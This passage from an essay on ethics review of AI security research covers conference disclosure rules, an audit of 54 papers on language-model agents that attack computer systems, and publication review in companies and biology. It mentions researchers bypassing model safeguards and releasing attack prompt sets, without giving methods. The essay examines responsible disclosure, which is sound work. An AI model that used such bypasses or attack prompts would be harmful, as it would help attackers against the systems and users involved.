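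The same conferences push authors to share their materials. USENIX Security expects authors to make the data and code behind a paper available when they submit it, or explain why they can't. One acceptable reason is to keep attackers from using a method before defences are in place. CCS accepts a similar reason and suggests sharing a redacted or synthetic version. At USENIX, if authors give reviewers the materials, acceptance depends on the materials remaining public, so on a plain reading authors can't let reviewers check a sensitive set of prompts and then withhold it.

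Authors may also learn to write ethics sections without thinking much about ethics. Hantke and colleagues report that USENIX Security rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round after it made the section mandatory, mostly because authors had left it out. Reviewers need more time to find a bad argument about misuse than to notice a missing section, and some interviewees feared that authors would have language models write the section.

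### The NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS checklist has separate questions about IRB approval, which concerns risks to study participants, and safeguards against misuse. The safeguards question gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of high-risk releases. The guidance suggests measures such as terms of use, restricted access and safety filters, and states that many papers need no safeguards.

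Authors decide whether the risk is high, so they can give different answers about the same material. Suppose two teams each publish 300 prompts that get shopping agents to buy the wrong product. One answers "not applicable" because every prompt uses a well-known trick. The other answers "yes" because users must tick a box promising not to misuse the file. Both answers could be honest, and anybody can download both sets. A third team might answer "no" and explain that it considered restricting the prompts but decided that other researchers needed them. A reviewer would learn more from this answer than from either of the others, and NeurIPS accepts "no" if the authors justify it.

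The checklist helps most when authors give their reasons in a sentence or two. A reviewer can then ask for a source for the claim that a trick is well known, or ask whether anybody checks the people who tick the box.

### What hacking papers report

Happe and Cito also tested how well researchers follow such rules before conferences enforce them. They searched a database and the papers that cited two early works, one of them their own, and collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about language-model agents that attack computer systems autonomously. Happe scored each paper on eleven points based on the Menlo Report and the conference rules. The points included whether the authors mentioned misuse and whether they told defenders how to protect themselves. Two language models repeated the scoring, and Happe and Cito settled the disagreements.

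Happe and Cito conclude that safeguards "commonly protect the experiment, not the public". In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that their work was dual-use, meaning attackers could use it as well as defenders. Only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse, such as disclosing a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders specific advice about AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described how they had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for example by running it on an isolated machine.

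The 15% depends on a strict definition and rises to 33% if general security advice counts. Half of the papers released neither code nor attack prompts, but only 7% included a statement that code was being withheld or restricted for security reasons, so some authors may have taken a precaution without saying so. Happe and Cito treat a missing statement as a gap in reporting and do not judge how the researchers behaved.

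In nine of the papers (17%), researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards to make it attack something, and none of these papers reported telling the model's provider. Researchers on three papers did warn providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so they knew whom to contact. Many of the bypasses may have been simple tricks that the providers already knew, but sending a short message would have taken little effort.

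The audit also shows that IRBs are rarely involved, even in research on software designed to break into computers. Happe and Cito judged that IRB review was not applicable to 44 of the 54 papers, usually because the agents attacked only the researchers' own test machines. One other paper reported a screening that found no approval necessary. The remaining nine reported no review, though they might have benefited from one, since some of the agents reached their targets over the public internet and an accident could have affected strangers.

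Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks. An agent that attacks whatever target its user names is more directly useful to a criminal than most test sets, so researchers who build one have more reason to take precautions. Some attack papers, including *Voluntary Servitude*, also do better on disclosure.

Most of the 54 papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so reporting may improve. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much else, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the people affected and the possible harms. They would rather conferences asked what concrete steps prevent the harm and how much harm the authors would accept. That seems right, and for a benchmark, an author could answer briefly by naming the prompts they left out, the developers they told and the prompts that still work.

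### Review inside companies

A company that does research without federal money or regulation may have no legal duty to consult an IRB, even when it studies people. Many technology companies review their employees' papers anyway, and this review can be much stricter than a university's, since a manager can forbid publication.

Company reviewers may be protecting the company's image rather than the public. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had begun asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics, such as face analysis. In at least three cases, the company had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. An IRB cannot let members with a conflicting interest take part in a review, but at a company that sells AI agents, all the reviewers work for a business with an interest in how its agents look.

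A developer's approval of a benchmark of attacks on its own product is hard to interpret. Its staff may know that the attacks no longer work, which is valuable information that nobody outside the company has. They may also have approved the benchmark because a competitor's agents did worse. The approval is more informative if the company says what it checked, as MLCommons did when it explained which harm categories it had discussed with child-safety experts.

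### Committees that do ask about misuse

Biologists have more experience with this question. In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. After the researchers revised their papers and presented more data, the board recommended in March 2012 that both be published, unanimously in one case and by 12 votes to 6 in the other. Both papers appeared that year.

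This review considered what readers might do with the papers, and weighed redaction as well as full publication. It was advisory and came after the teams had done the experiments and written the papers. The board changed its mind within four months, which suggests that even experts with access to the details find such risks hard to judge, though it may also show that asking authors for more information works.

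A US policy that took effect in 2015 moved decisions about publication earlier in the research process. Universities with federal funding had to set up committees to review work on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if it could produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease resist treatment. If the committee found a serious risk of misuse, the university had to agree with its funder on a plan to reduce it, which could include how and when to publish. The government revised the policy in 2024, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for another revision.

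Biosafety committees, by contrast, check the safety of workers, the public and the environment when researchers handle hazardous biological material, according to SACHRP. They mostly guard against leaks and accidents, so a biologist can have biosafety approval for an experiment whose published method would help a terrorist.

A fixed list makes it easy to decide which biology projects need review. Adversarial examples would be harder to list, because the same prompt can be harmless against one model and dangerous against another. A committee for AI research could still choose what to review by potential harm, for instance by reviewing every prompt that helps with weapons of mass destruction but not those that produce rude poems.

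Stanford University has tried a broader process, the Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021. They set it up because IRBs consider harm to human subjects, while much of the harm from AI research falls on society. Researchers who win a grant from one of the university's AI programmes can't receive the money until they complete the review. They describe how the project could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel of academics from several fields responds, sometimes asking for changes.

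The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The problems it raised most often included possible misuse and harm to minority groups. In a survey of researchers who had been through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to submit future projects.

These are encouraging results for a review that could have become a formality. But the researchers were judging a process run by their own university, which may also fund their next project. The survey also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm. The 58% figure is more informative, because a researcher who only wanted to be polite would not have needed to claim that the project had changed.

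Institutional review happens before the research starts, when researchers can still choose a safer design, such as testing on an imitation shop instead of a real one, and plan whom to warn. But the panel can't judge adversarial prompts that don't exist yet. If a benchmark unexpectedly produces a universal jailbreak a year later, someone has to review the benchmark again before release.

### How to read a claim of review

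The least informative claim is that the university's IRB required no approval. If the authors described the work to the board accurately, this gives readers some assurance that they did not experiment on people without oversight. Approval for a survey is slightly more informative, because the board has considered whether the questions could harm the participants. Neither shows whether a criminal could use the file.

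Acceptance by a conference with an ethics committee is slightly better evidence, since reviewers who understand attacks had a chance to object. It is still weak evidence, because they may never have discussed the release. In the Linux case, one reviewer raised a concern, and the conference accepted the paper anyway.

A review is good evidence about whether publication was responsible only if the reviewers saw the examples, knew which ones still worked, and could have changed what the authors released. The reviewers don't need to be an official body. For example, an author might report that two security researchers at another university tried all 400 prompts before release and asked the author to withhold 12 that still worked on an unpatched banking agent, and that the author did so. A reader can check much of this by asking the two researchers, and the release is safer without those 12 prompts.
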